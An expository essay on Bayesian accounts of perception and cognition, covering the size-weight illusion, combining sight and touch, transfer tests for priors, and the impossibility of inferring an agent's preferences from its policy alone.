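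The rejoinder is strongest on teleological explanation. If a different prior and likelihood would fit the same behaviour equally well, a good fit does not show which problem the behaviour solves. A prior favouring slow motion explains why people see motion as they do only if most motion in the world is slow, or was when the habit formed. Griffiths and colleagues accept that an argument for optimality needs "strong constraints" on its assumptions, and they cite the study of everyday predictions as an example. But explaining behaviour by its optimality requires the same constraints, because the explanation fails if the behaviour is optimal only in an imaginary world.

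The distinction between frameworks and models is correct, but it does not defend a model that keeps its name while its prior changes. The 2002 slow-motion model's prediction about fast patterns was wrong. By Griffiths and colleagues' own standard, its replacement should now be judged on whether it predicts anything new.

### Fundamentalists and the enlightened

Matt Jones and Bradley Love had made a similar argument in 2011. They used the name "Bayesian Fundamentalism" for work that derives behaviour from the task and the environment with little attention to what happens in the head. They preferred "Bayesian Enlightenment", in which researchers also make and test claims about mental representations and processes.

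Nick Chater and other leading modellers answered that fundamentalism was "purely a construct" of the critics' imagination. Bowers and Davis replied by quoting Anderson, who had written that a rational theory "focuses us on what is outside the head rather than what is inside". Few modellers may have held the extreme position as a matter of principle, but a paper that reports only an optimal solution and a good fit to the data has the same weakness whatever its authors believe.

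Bowers and Davis draw a different distinction. Their "methodological" Bayesians use the optimum as a benchmark and leave the mechanism open, while their "theoretical" Bayesians hold that the mind stores priors and multiplies them by likelihoods, at least approximately. Griffiths and colleagues say that most modellers are close to the first group and that the second may have no members. Bowers and Davis doubt that the benchmark adds much if the mechanism is not Bayesian. They would change their minds if a Bayesian analysis identified a surprising solution, or predicted something that existing non-Bayesian models miss.

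### Tying the likelihood to the prior

Efficient coding offers a way to meet that demand. According to the *efficient coding hypothesis*, a sensory system devotes most of its limited resources to the stimuli it encounters most often. For example, people are better at noticing small changes in the angle of horizontal and vertical edges, which are more common than slanted ones.

If this is right, a modeller can no longer choose the prior and the likelihood separately, because a common stimulus must also be one that people perceive precisely. Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker turned this into two equations. The *discrimination threshold*, D, is the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect at a given value x. If p is the prior, then

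D(x) ∝ 1 / p(x)

bias at x ∝ the slope of D(x)² at x

The second equation allows a bias *away* from what is common. Suppose small boxes usually weigh about 200 grams, so a person distinguishes weights well near 200 grams and poorly near 400. She lifts a small box, and her hand registers 400 grams. Because her perception gets coarser as weights get rarer, a weight of 470 grams might feel the same to her, but 330 grams would feel different. The average of the weights that remain plausible is therefore above 400 grams, and the box feels heavier than it is. If a large box usually weighs 600 grams, her perception is coarser below 400 grams than above it, so a large box that registers 400 grams feels lighter than it is. This bias can be larger than the prior's bias toward common weights if the loss is the square of the error.

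Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, applied these equations to Peters and colleagues' published results. In a large sample of everyday objects, the logarithms of volume and mass had a correlation of 0.67, so larger objects are usually heavier. He reproduced the illusion with a single prior of this general shape and no categories of density. Unlike the earlier model, his also captured how the illusion grew with the weight of the cubes and differed between pairs with the same ratio of volumes. The model captured much of the variation in how consistently people answered, although it underestimated this variation for the lighter cubes.

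The best-fitting prior was almost nine times as wide as the distribution of everyday objects that Peters and colleagues had measured for an earlier study. On a logarithmic scale, the masses of real objects of a given volume had a standard deviation of 0.361, compared with 3.22 for the fitted prior. Bays suggests that the sample of objects may be unrepresentative, or that people have only weak expectations about unfamiliar cubes. He also modelled an illusion in which people lift cubes of identical size and weight that seem to be made of aluminium, wood or polystyrene, and the polystyrene one feels heaviest. The fitted standard deviation there was 10.3, though knowing an object's material as well as its size ought to make its weight easier to guess. The direction of the prior can therefore be taken from measurements of real objects, but its width is still fitted to people's behaviour.

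*Mass Is All That Matters in the Size–Weight Illusion* describes a training study in which people spent several days lifting specially made objects, the smaller of which were heavier. Their illusion weakened and finally reversed, which is evidence that experience affects it. The researchers changed the environment and observed the resulting change in perception, which nobody had done in the studies of forgetting. The result fits efficient coding, but it also fits older theories in which an object feels heavy because it is heavier than expected.

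Bays's model also makes a riskier prediction. If size and weight are linked in experience, an object's weight should slightly distort its apparent size. The one study Bays knew of that had looked for this effect did not find it, perhaps because participants saw only glowing balls in the dark and pulled on them by a string. Another study, *The integration of size and weight cues for perception and action*, reports evidence for the effect from a task in which participants felt an object's weight with one hand and showed its size with the other.

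### When the weights differ

Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025), in *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, tested these models on a wider range of objects. They made 15 plastic cubes that differed in size, weight and density but otherwise looked alike. Thirty people lifted the cubes in 105 different pairings and estimated both weights each time. Size and density were uncorrelated across the set, so people could not learn a new relationship between them during the experiment.

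The illusion appeared even when the densities were almost the same, so it does not require a large violation of expectations. Density also influenced felt weight about three times as much when the two cubes weighed the same as when their weights were very different. Researchers had used only pairs of equal weight, so they had been studying the condition in which density matters most.

The account with three density hypotheses explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in people's biases, even with its parameters refitted. The best fit gave the equal-density hypothesis a probability of almost zero, whereas Peters and colleagues had given it 0.8. For some pairs of equal size and different weight, the account predicted that people would underestimate the difference, but they overestimated it. On this evidence, the three hypotheses don't explain more than the illusion they were designed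 for, though it was reasonable in 2016 to hope that they would.

Bays's model predicted the average bias for each cube reasonably well, but it did not match the scatter in people's answers. It also could not explain why a cube's felt weight depended partly on the other cube in the pair, because it treats each object separately.

Pisu and colleagues then built their own efficient-coding model for pairs of objects. It had a flexible prior and 12 parameters, and it explained 98.8 per cent of the variation in the perceived ratio of the two weights. The fitted prior was plausible because larger objects were heavier and slightly less dense, as they are in the world. A descriptive formula with seven parameters did very slightly better, but it does not explain why people perceive weight this way.

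The same prior also had to predict how consistently people would answer, and it did not. People were most consistent when the two *weights* were similar, whereas the model predicted that consistency would depend mainly on how similar the two *volumes* were. Each person judged each pair only twice, so Pisu and colleagues could see this pattern in the group but not reliably in individuals. They also found that the model did not explain how the bias was divided between the two objects, and they do not think the illusion is Bayesian after all.

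They note that a complex enough prior can explain any pattern of bias, so the close fit was weak evidence for their model. Efficient coding gave them a reason to reject the model, because adjusting the prior to fit the biases would also change the predictions about consistency.

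## Combining sight and touch, and whether priors are real

Pisu and colleagues checked the scatter in people's answers only after fitting their model. Ernst and Banks (2002) first measured the scatter when people judged an object's height by sight alone or by touch alone, then used it to predict how the same people would judge height when they could both see and feel the object. They assumed a flat prior, which makes every height equally probable beforehand, so they had no prior to adjust after seeing the results.

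### A bar that people see and feel

Suppose sight and touch each give an estimate of an object's height, with bell-shaped noise that is independent of the noise in the other sense. The combined estimate with the lowest variance is a weighted average, in which the weight of each sense is proportional to the inverse of its variance:

weight on sight = (1 / sight variance) / (1 / sight variance + 1 / touch variance)

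combined variance = (sight variance × touch variance) / (sight variance + touch variance)

If the standard deviation is 1 millimetre for sight and 2 for touch, the variances are 1 and 4 and their inverses are 1 and 0.25. The weight on sight is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for touch. A bar that looks 56 millimetres tall and feels 51 should therefore seem 55. The combined variance is 0.8, so the standard deviation is about 0.89 millimetres. Adding touch makes the judgement slightly more precise than sight alone, even though touch is the less precise sense.

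Ernst and Banks's four observers looked in a mirror at a three-dimensional image of a horizontal bar, about 55 millimetres tall. They gripped a virtual bar between finger and thumb behind the mirror, which hid their hand, while two robotic devices pushed back on their fingertips as a solid bar would. To make sight less reliable, Ernst and Banks randomly shifted the dots that made up the image in depth. The bar stood out 3 centimetres from its background, and the range of the shifts was 0, 67, 133 or 200 per cent of that distance.

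In the single-sense trials, people saw or felt two bars for a second each and said which was taller. The discrimination threshold was the difference in height at which they picked the taller bar 84 per cent of the time. These are the approximate average thresholds at the two extremes of noise, with the predictions that follow from them:

| Noise in the image | Threshold, sight alone | Threshold, touch alone | Predicted weight on sight | Predicted threshold, both senses |
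|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 2.2 mm | 4.7 mm | 0.82 | 2.0 mm |
| 200 per cent | 11 mm | 4.7 mm | 0.15 | 4.3 mm |

To measure the weights people actually used, Ernst and Banks made the seen and felt heights of one bar differ by up to 6 millimetres, which nobody noticed. They then found which ordinary bar, whose seen and felt heights matched, seemed equally tall. If a bar that looks 58 millimetres tall and feels 52 seems as tall as an ordinary bar of 57, the person's estimate is five sixths of the way from the felt height to the seen one, so her weight on sight is 0.83.

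The measured weights and thresholds were close to the predictions. As the image became noisier, people's judgements moved from the seen height towards the felt one. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the second they were given to look. The rule also explains why sight had seemed to dominate touch in many earlier experiments, since sight should dominate whenever it is much more precise than touch. In one experiment, people held a square while seeing it through a lens that made it look rectangular, and the shape they perceived depended almost entirely on what they saw.

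This test could have refuted the theory more easily than most of those in the dispute so far. The single-sense trials supplied all the numbers for the prediction, and people could have departed from it by using fixed weights or by relying on the better sense alone. Thresholds at the extreme noise levels would not have revealed reliance on one sense, since 2.0 millimetres is hardly different from 2.2. But combining the senses should lower the threshold by about 29 per cent when they are about equally precise, and the intermediate noise levels came closer to that condition.

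Four observers is a small sample, and other tasks have given less clear results. *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (2025) reports an experiment in which 30 people judged weight by sight, by touch and by both. Twenty-four were more precise using both senses than using their better one alone, but the group as a whole fell reliably short of the optimal prediction.

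### What a good fit leaves open

In 2004, the neuroscientists David Knill and Alexandre Pouget proposed the "Bayesian coding hypothesis", that the brain represents information as probability distributions and computes with them. They thought the way people combine their senses was perhaps the most persuasive evidence for it. But Colombo and Seriès, in *Bayes in the Brain*, point out that other methods can produce estimates that combine the senses without representing probabilities.

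One of these methods is a look-up table, which pairs each kind of situation with a response. Someone who has spent years picking things up might have learned to trust her eyes when the view is clear and her fingers when it is murky. If she adjusts these habits whenever she makes a mistake, they will end up close to the optimal weights, because those weights produce the smallest errors. She doesn't need to estimate any variance. Ernst and Banks gave their observers no feedback, so this explanation is possible but less convenient, since the table would have to come from earlier experience and apply to an unfamiliar kind of visual noise.

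*Bayesian Cue Integration as a Developmental Outcome of Reward Mediated Learning* supports the general point with a computer simulation. Its model learned through reward to turn towards objects it could see and hear. After 100,000 training steps, the distribution of its errors matched the optimal Bayesian prediction well.

Ernst and Banks also proposed a mechanism that doesn't calculate variances explicitly. In it, each visual neuron responds most strongly to a particular height, so a clear image produces a sharp peak of activity across the population and a noisy image produces a broad one. Touch neurons respond in a similar way. If the brain multiplies the two patterns point by point, the peak of the product lies nearer to the sharper of the two, as the rule requires. A defender of Bayesian coding could accept this mechanism, since the breadth of the activity is a kind of record of how uncertain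 each sense is. A look-up table contains no such record, but it could also produce behaviour that matches the rule.

### Choices fix only a product

Ernst and Banks assumed a flat prior, so their results are little evidence about whether people have priors. When a prior does matter, it is even harder to infer from people's choices what produced them. The onlooker who watched the forager leave her spotted mushrooms could not tell whether her prior or her loss function explained the choice, because a change in one can be exactly offset by a change in the other.

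A driver at night sees a dim shape on the road, which is either a deer or a shadow. She should brake if

P(shape | deer) / P(shape | shadow) × prior odds of a deer × loss ratio > 1

where the loss ratio is how many times worse it is to hit a deer than to brake for nothing. Suppose she thinks the odds of a deer are 1 to 4 and that hitting one is 8 times as bad. The last two terms multiply to 2, so she brakes whenever the shape is more than half as probable for a deer as for a shadow. Her brother thinks a deer and a shadow equally likely, but considers a collision only twice as bad as a needless stop. His terms also multiply to 2. They will brake for exactly the same shapes, however many nights a passenger spends watching them.

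The same holds when there are more than two possibilities. The expected loss of an action is a sum over possible states of the world, and each term contains the product prior × likelihood × loss. If a theorist doubles the prior for one state and halves the loss of every action in that state, none of these products changes. Rescaling the priors to sum to one then multiplies every action's expected loss by the same factor, so the best action stays the same.

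A road sign could distinguish the two drivers. Suppose it gives the odds on this road as nine shadows for every deer. If both adopt these odds and keep their own loss ratios, the sister's terms multiply to 8/9 and her brother's to 2/9. She will now brake when a deer is slightly more likely than a shadow to produce the shape she sees, and he will wait until a deer is 4.5 times as likely to produce it. The sign can only have this effect on people who hold their expectations and their losses separately. A third driver, who has learned from experience only which shapes to brake for, has no prior for the sign to replace.

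### Transfer to new conditions

The vision scientists Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian turned this idea into a test in 2009. They showed that someone who learns a separate response for each pairing of prior and likelihood can look optimal without learning any probabilities. When a familiar prior is paired with an unfamiliar likelihood, that person needs feedback to learn a new response, whereas someone who has learned the prior itself should combine it with the new likelihood at once. This immediate success is called *Bayesian transfer*.

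In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) asked people to find a hidden octopus on a computer screen. Eight dots, described in the instructions as tentacles, roughly indicated its position. From feedback after every trial, people could also learn that the black octopus and the white one appeared in different parts of the screen, and that the position of one varied more than that of the other. The more variable positions had a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the screen's width.

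For three blocks of 300 trials, the dots were either tightly clustered or moderately spread, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 3 per cent of the screen's width. The last two blocks added widely spread dots, with a standard deviation of 6 per cent. The centre of eight dots has an eighth of the variance of a single dot, so the best weight on the dots for the wandering octopus is

6.25 / (6.25 + 9/8) = 0.85 for moderately spread dots

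6.25 / (6.25 + 36/8) = 0.58 for widely spread dots

A Bayesian should reduce the weight by this much as soon as the new dots appear. The 26 people in the first experiment reduced it slightly, but the difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.103; chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten). Someone building a table from feedback should have improved over the last two blocks, but the participants did not.

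Kiryakova and colleagues then told 12 new people that one octopus tends to stay in a particular area and the other "moves quite a bit". This group gave the widely spread dots reliably less weight than the moderately spread ones (p = 0.034), and a direct comparison of the two experiments confirmed that the instructions made a difference. One sentence about how the octopuses move helped people apply what they knew, which is easier to explain if they had learned something about the octopuses than if they had only learned responses to dots.

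Both groups still relied far too much on the dots. So did a third group of 12 people, who saw all three spreads from the beginning and had nothing to transfer. Poor performance with the new dots therefore did not by itself show that transfer had failed. Kiryakova and colleagues compared three models. The best one assumed that people allow for their own errors in finding the centre of the dots, but forget that the octopus may not be at that centre. Even this model predicted less weight on the dots than people gave them.

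Kiryakova and colleagues acknowledge that people in their test could have learned a new response to the widely spread dots from feedback, because they still saw the octopus's true position after each trial. An earlier experiment, which the paper describes, had ruled this out. People learned one prior with two likelihoods, then a second prior with only one of them. When the other likelihood returned, now without feedback, they immediately weighted it differently than they had under the first prior.

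### Measuring transfer separately from optimality

Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) dealt with both problems in *Are we really Bayesian?*. In their task, someone throws a coin into a pond, five dots mark the splashes, and the participant has to place a net over the coin. Participants saw where the coin had landed during learning, but saw only their score in the transfer phase.

Lin and colleagues also devised a *transfer score*, which divides the change in a person's weight on the splashes by the change that Bayes' rule requires, given the prior and likelihood implied by her behaviour during learning. If her weight should fall from 0.8 to 0.6 but falls only to 0.7, her score is 0.5. A score of 1 means full transfer and 0 means none. Someone who relies too heavily on the splashes throughout can still score 1.

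The first experiment tested whether learning two priors at once overloads people. They learned, for example, about an accurate thrower with tight splashes and an inaccurate thrower with scattered ones, either in separate blocks or mixed together. They then saw a new combination, the inaccurate thrower with tight splashes. The second experiment used one prior and three spreads of splashes. One group learned with the narrowest and widest spreads and then saw the middle one, while the other learned with the two narrower spreads and then saw the widest. Lin and colleagues ran each experiment twice, and the two runs of the first experiment had 96 and 159 people.

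| What people had learned | What was new | Score, first sample | Score, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two priors, in separate blocks | A pairing of familiar parts | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Two priors, mixed together | A pairing of familiar parts | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Narrowest and widest spreads | A spread in between | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Two narrower spreads | A wider spread | 0.35 | 0.40 |

(The first two scores in the third column are means and the others are medians.)

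Learning the priors separately made no reliable difference. In both experiments, people transferred more than a lookup table would allow and, in most conditions, less than Bayes' rule requires. They did better with a spread inside the range they had experienced than with one outside it. The difference was marginal in the first sample (p = 0.08) and reliable in the second (p = 0.02). Someone who had learned how coins and splashes are related should have done equally well with both.

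A Bayesian model still fitted the data better than three other models. One left out the prior, one used a linear rule to turn the scatter of the splashes into a weight, and one compared the splashes with remembered examples of where coins had landed. People also did no better in the last ten trials with a new pairing than in the first ten, so they were probably not learning from their scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that people learn an approximation to Bayesian inference that works well near the cases they have practised and less well further away.

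The low scores outside the familiar range are less certain than they look, because calculating them requires Lin and colleagues to infer each person's prior from her weight on the splashes. If the weight is w, her prior variance is w / (1 − w) times the variance of the evidence. A weight of 0.98 implies a ratio of 49, and a weight of 0.99 implies 99, so a small error in measuring the weight can double the inferred prior variance. The people who later encountered the wider spread had median weights of 0.99 and 0.98 during learning. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, exclude the most extreme cases and think the problem is unlikely to have produced the pattern, but it would be better to repeat the comparison with evidence that people rely on less.

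### Swapping the prior and the cost together

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the trade-off that had let the two drivers behave alike. In colour science, a *metamer* is a pair of physically different lights that look the same. Sohn and Jazayeri's metamers are different pairs of a prior and a cost function that require the same behaviour. They observed how people behaved when the experiment switched from one pair to another.

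Suppose the sister moves, without being told of any difference, to a district where deer and shadows are equally common and hitting a deer is only twice as bad as stopping, perhaps because the deer are smaller. The best rule for braking is the same as before, so a driver who has learned only the rule will continue to perform well, which is evidence that she has no prior. If she tracks frequencies and costs separately, she may notice the extra deer before she notices that they do less damage. She will then combine even odds with her old loss ratio of 8 and brake for shapes that a deer is only an eighth as likely as a shadow to produce. This mistake is evidence that she has a prior, and it will disappear as she learns the new cost and returns to her original behaviour.

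Sohn and Jazayeri applied the test to two tasks that researchers had previously explained with Bayesian theory. The results supported the Bayesian account of how people judge time intervals, but not of how they correct for a rotation between their movements and what they see. People had learned the two tasks in different ways, which their similar success had hidden. Whether people have priors may therefore depend on the task, and a study of one task gives limited evidence about another.

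### As-if and realist interpretations

Colombo and Seriès used Ernst and Banks's experiment as their main example in arguing for *instrumentalism*, the view that a scientific model is a tool for predicting and organising observations. Ernst and Banks had started from abstract considerations about how to combine information, not from facts about the nervous system, and their model predicted what people would say without describing anything inside them. This is the as-if interpretation that Anderson and Schooler had adopted for memory. Colombo and Seriès hold it only for now, because they think we could learn that the brain is Bayesian if such models came to predict the workings of neurons as reliably as they predict behaviour.

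They also place Bayesian models at Marr's level of representation and algorithm, unlike most writers in this dispute. In their view, a computational-level theory specifies only that the system has to turn noisy measurements into an estimate, and Bayesian inference is one way to do it. If so, a Bayesian and a person with a look-up table could share a computational theory but use different algorithms. This is right as long as conditions stay the same. Once the inputs include a road sign or an unfamiliar spread of dots, the two give different answers, so they compute different functions. On the descriptive reading, then, transfer tests can refute a computational-level theory without anyone examining the algorithm.

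The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends the realist interpretation. According to Williams and Drayson's *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, he holds that causal structures between input and output carry out Bayesian inferences, and he contrasts this view with treating the models as useful fictions. Transfer is the kind of evidence a realist needs. If someone who has learned where an octopus lives treats unfamiliar dots differently as a result, it is natural to say she has acquired a lasting expectation that can affect many responses. Lin and colleagues found partial transfer in their experiments, which supports a qualified realism in which the expectation is real but people do not use it everywhere they could.

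The philosopher Ned Block objects that Bayesian cognitive science is not committed to internal representations of this kind. He also argues that exact Bayesian calculation is often intractable, so a model that requires it cannot literally describe what a brain does. Williams and Drayson reply that a model can be approximately true if the brain approximates the calculation in a feasible way. This reply works for only some approximations, because a look-up table also approximates Bayesian inference, at least in familiar conditions, but contains no prior. A realist therefore has to say which approximations keep the prior and the likelihood as separate parts.

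Carlos Zednik and Frank Jäkel take a more pragmatic view, treating Bayesian modelling as part of a strategy for reverse-engineering the mind. Researchers use a model of the best solution as a guide to which algorithms and neural mechanisms to look for. They can search for the model's parts and keep the ones they find, without deciding in advance whether those parts are real. The multiplying neurons in Ernst and Banks's article are a modest example, since the mathematics came before the possible mechanism.

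Williams and Drayson think much of the argument confuses two questions. One is whether a model describes the mechanism between input and output or leaves it as a black box. The other is whether to believe the model or only use it. These questions are separate, though philosophers tend to assume that black-box models must be instrumentalist and mechanistic ones must be realist. For example, a biologist can explain that cicadas emerge after a prime number of years because this reduces their encounters with other species' life cycles. She believes this explanation, although it doesn't describe how a cicada counts the years. Someone could also use a detailed model of neurons as a convenient fiction.

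This corrects a common mistake, and it lets Bowers and Davis's "methodological" Bayesians, who leave the mechanism open, claim that their models explain something. But it gives no further reason to think that there are priors in the head. A model of forgetting that uses the frequency of words in headlines can be true of both headlines and forgetting even if nothing in memory represents those frequencies. Williams and Drayson's argument allows us to be realists about that model. Whether the *person* has a prior is a question about mechanism, and transfer tests provide evidence about it that the model's success does not.

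### Rahnev and Denison's case against the optimality test

All of these positions can accept that people fall short of the optimum, as they did in most of the experiments above. In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), the psychologists Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected many cases in which perception departs from the best possible performance. They argued that researchers should stop asking whether perception is optimal, since the answer depends on the theorist's assumptions. They wanted researchers instead to find out what likelihoods, priors, cost functions and decision rules people actually have, and to build a model of the ordinary observer that holds across tasks.

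The octopus experiments show why Rahnev and Denison's approach is attractive. Judged only on whether they were optimal, all three groups failed, just as they would have if they had known nothing about where the octopuses lived. But trials with no dots showed that people in the first two experiments had learned both home areas and roughly how far each octopus strayed. A score for closeness to the optimum doesn't show how people used this knowledge, which is where the interesting results are. Like the descriptive use of Bayes' rule for everyday predictions, their approach keeps the mathematics but drops the claim that people do as well as possible.

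Ernst and Banks did, however, get their prediction from optimality. Many rules for combining two senses are possible, but assuming that people use the best one let them test a specific rule without fitting any weights.

The trade-off between priors and losses also makes Rahnev and Denison's programme harder than it sounds. The same departure from the optimum could come from a mistake about frequencies or an unusual attitude to errors, so researchers have to measure some of the factors separately. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* (2026) tries to do this for sight and hearing. Its participants locate things by sight alone and by hearing alone, which narrows down the possible priors and noise for each sense. The researchers then use these to explain what people do when they see and hear something at once.

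## One policy explained by many objectives

An onlooker who sees only a few of a driver's choices can learn more by putting up a road sign and watching what changes. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even if he knew what she would do on every possible road, with every possible sign, he still couldn't work out what she wanted. Their subject is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer infers people's goals from their actions, usually to help them. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the computer has to infer both their goals and how they turn those goals into actions.

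Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent in three parts. Its *policy* is a rule that gives its action in each state. A *reward function* gives each action in each state a score from −1 to 1. A *planner* takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner returns that policy for that reward function.

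### A mouse in two rooms

A mouse lives in a box with two rooms and a piece of cheese in the right-hand one. In either room it can cross to the other or stay. Its policy is to cross when it is on the left and stay when it is on the right. The obvious explanation is that it likes cheese and plans how to reach it, but Armstrong and Mindermann give three other explanations, which they call degenerate and which work for any policy whatever:

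| Planner | Reward on the left (cross, stay) | Reward on the right (cross, stay) | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns this policy whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Cross, then stay |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Cross, then stay |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Cross, then stay |

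The indifferent mouse wants nothing and acts from habit. The greedy mouse is perfectly rational and enjoys doing exactly what it does. The anti-greedy mouse hates doing those things and always picks whatever it hates most.

The greedy explanation is the simplest form of trivial rationalizability, since its reward function copies the behaviour. If the mouse had sat in the left-hand room and starved, a reward function built the same way would have made starving optimal.

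### Why watching is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, because the indifferent planner returns the mouse's policy whatever reward function it receives. The mouse's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving cheese, hating it or caring only about the colour of the walls. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result with Hume's point about "is" and "ought", since only a further assumption about an agent's planner can connect what the agent does with what it should do to get what it wants.

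A helper who doesn't know the mouse's goals can do little to limit the harm he may cause. Suppose he must either give or withhold cheese, and one choice is worth 1 to the mouse and the other −1, but he doesn't know which. Either choice could fall 2 short of the best result. If he tosses a coin, he averages 0 and falls 1 short in both cases, which is half as much. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann borrow, implies that for any policy the helper follows, some reward function leaves him short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

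The same ambiguity affects judgements about manipulation. A program might show people pushy advertisements, record that they buy the product, and infer that they love it. One explanation is that they are still rational and now want the product. Another is that their wants haven't changed, but the advertisements have overridden their judgement. Both explanations fit everything people do before and after seeing the advertisements.

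### Does simplicity help?

Few people would take seriously the idea that a mouse plans brilliantly to get what it hates, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject this explanation for being needlessly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000 bits long. We can turn any compatible pair of planner and reward into a program for the policy by adding perhaps 20 bits that run the planner on the reward. Every compatible pair must therefore be at least 980 bits long, or the policy would have a program shorter than 1,000 bits. We can also build a degenerate pair from the policy's shortest program by adding an instruction such as "ignore the reward", which takes perhaps another 20 bits. This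 pair is 1,020 bits long, at most 40 bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

The cheese-hating mouse also has a short description. If we negate both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation, the behaviour stays the same and the program hardly grows.

A 40-bit difference may still be large. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so 40 bits change the odds by a factor of about a trillion. If the sensible explanation took 980 bits and the degenerate one 1,020, the prior would favour the sensible one by that factor. Even if the minus signs added only five bits, the odds against the opposite goal would be 32 to 1, though that is not much protection when a mistake means doing the reverse of what someone wants. To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that sensible explanations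 of human behaviour are much longer than degenerate ones, which they present as a conjecture.

The lengths also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol "0" and every rival is very long. The result doesn't hold in such a language, but only because its designer had already decided which explanation was right. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, have short programs. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

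A reasonable *explanation* is harder to define. Armstrong and Mindermann mean one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they argue that such judgements contain a lot of information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals has to separate how much they value the chocolate from the effect of the digits. People's judgements also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which of two gambles was rational after hearing an argument.

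Disagreement among judges is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it seems. It implies that there are many reasonable explanations and that specifying the one a particular judge prefers takes extra information, but the shortest of them might need very little. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring goals from behaviour, despite thousands of years of interest in human rationality, though they call this indicative rather than a proof.

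For a rational enough agent, the sensible explanation should be among the simplest. Suppose the mouse runs through a thousand mazes and always takes the shortest route to the cheese. A table of its moves would be very long, so the shortest program for its policy probably finds the cheese and calculates a route, which is more or less the sensible explanation. But the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, can contain the same program. From simplicity we can infer that the location of the cheese affects what the mouse does, but not whether the cheese is a goal or part of a complicated habit.

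Other measures of simplicity have the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy one in the rest could still meet this requirement.

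People nevertheless attribute goals to one another all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that nobody could have learned these *normative assumptions* from observation alone.

### What a fixed loss rules out

Bayesian modellers usually make such an assumption by fixing the loss function. They can then ask whether a given rule is optimal for *some* prior. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this question in the 1940s, and his *complete class theorem* is often cited as showing that all sensible behaviour is Bayesian.

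The forager's mushrooms illustrate it. As before, 80 per cent of poisonous mushrooms have spots and 20 per cent of edible ones do, and eating a poisonous mushroom or leaving a good one has a loss of 1. She has four simple rules to choose from:

| Rule | Expected loss if the mushroom is poisonous | Expected loss if it is edible | Prior probability of poison that makes the rule optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
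| Eat everything | 1 | 0 | 0.2 or less |
| Eat only plain ones | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Eat nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.8 or more |
| Eat only spotted ones | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |

Eating only the spotted mushrooms does worse than eating only the plain ones, whether the mushroom is poisonous or edible. Any prior gives a weighted average of the two columns, and 0.8 is greater than 0.2 whatever the weights, so no prior can make eating only the spotted ones optimal.

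One rule *dominates* another if its expected loss is no greater in any state and smaller in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if nothing dominates it. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, summarise what holds when there are finitely many states, losses are finite and the forager may choose between rules at random:

- Every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior.
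- Every rule that is Bayes-optimal for a prior giving each state a positive probability is admissible.

A graph shows where the prior comes from. Each rule is a point, with its loss for poisonous mushrooms on one axis and its loss for edible ones on the other. If the forager can choose between two rules at random, she can also reach every point on the line between them, so the points she can reach form a solid shape without dents. The admissible rules lie on its lower left edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the prior. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) uses the same construction for any finite number of states, with a flat surface called a hyperplane in place of the line.

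The requirement that every state have a positive probability is easy to overlook. Suppose only poisonous mushrooms are blue, and a man is certain that there are no poisonous mushrooms. His prior gives no probability to seeing a blue mushroom, so a rule that includes eating them has no lower expected payoff. "Eat everything" is therefore optimal for him, although "eat everything except blue ones" dominates it. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) states the theorem as a full equivalence between admissible and Bayes-optimal rules, which is too strong on the usual definition of admissibility.

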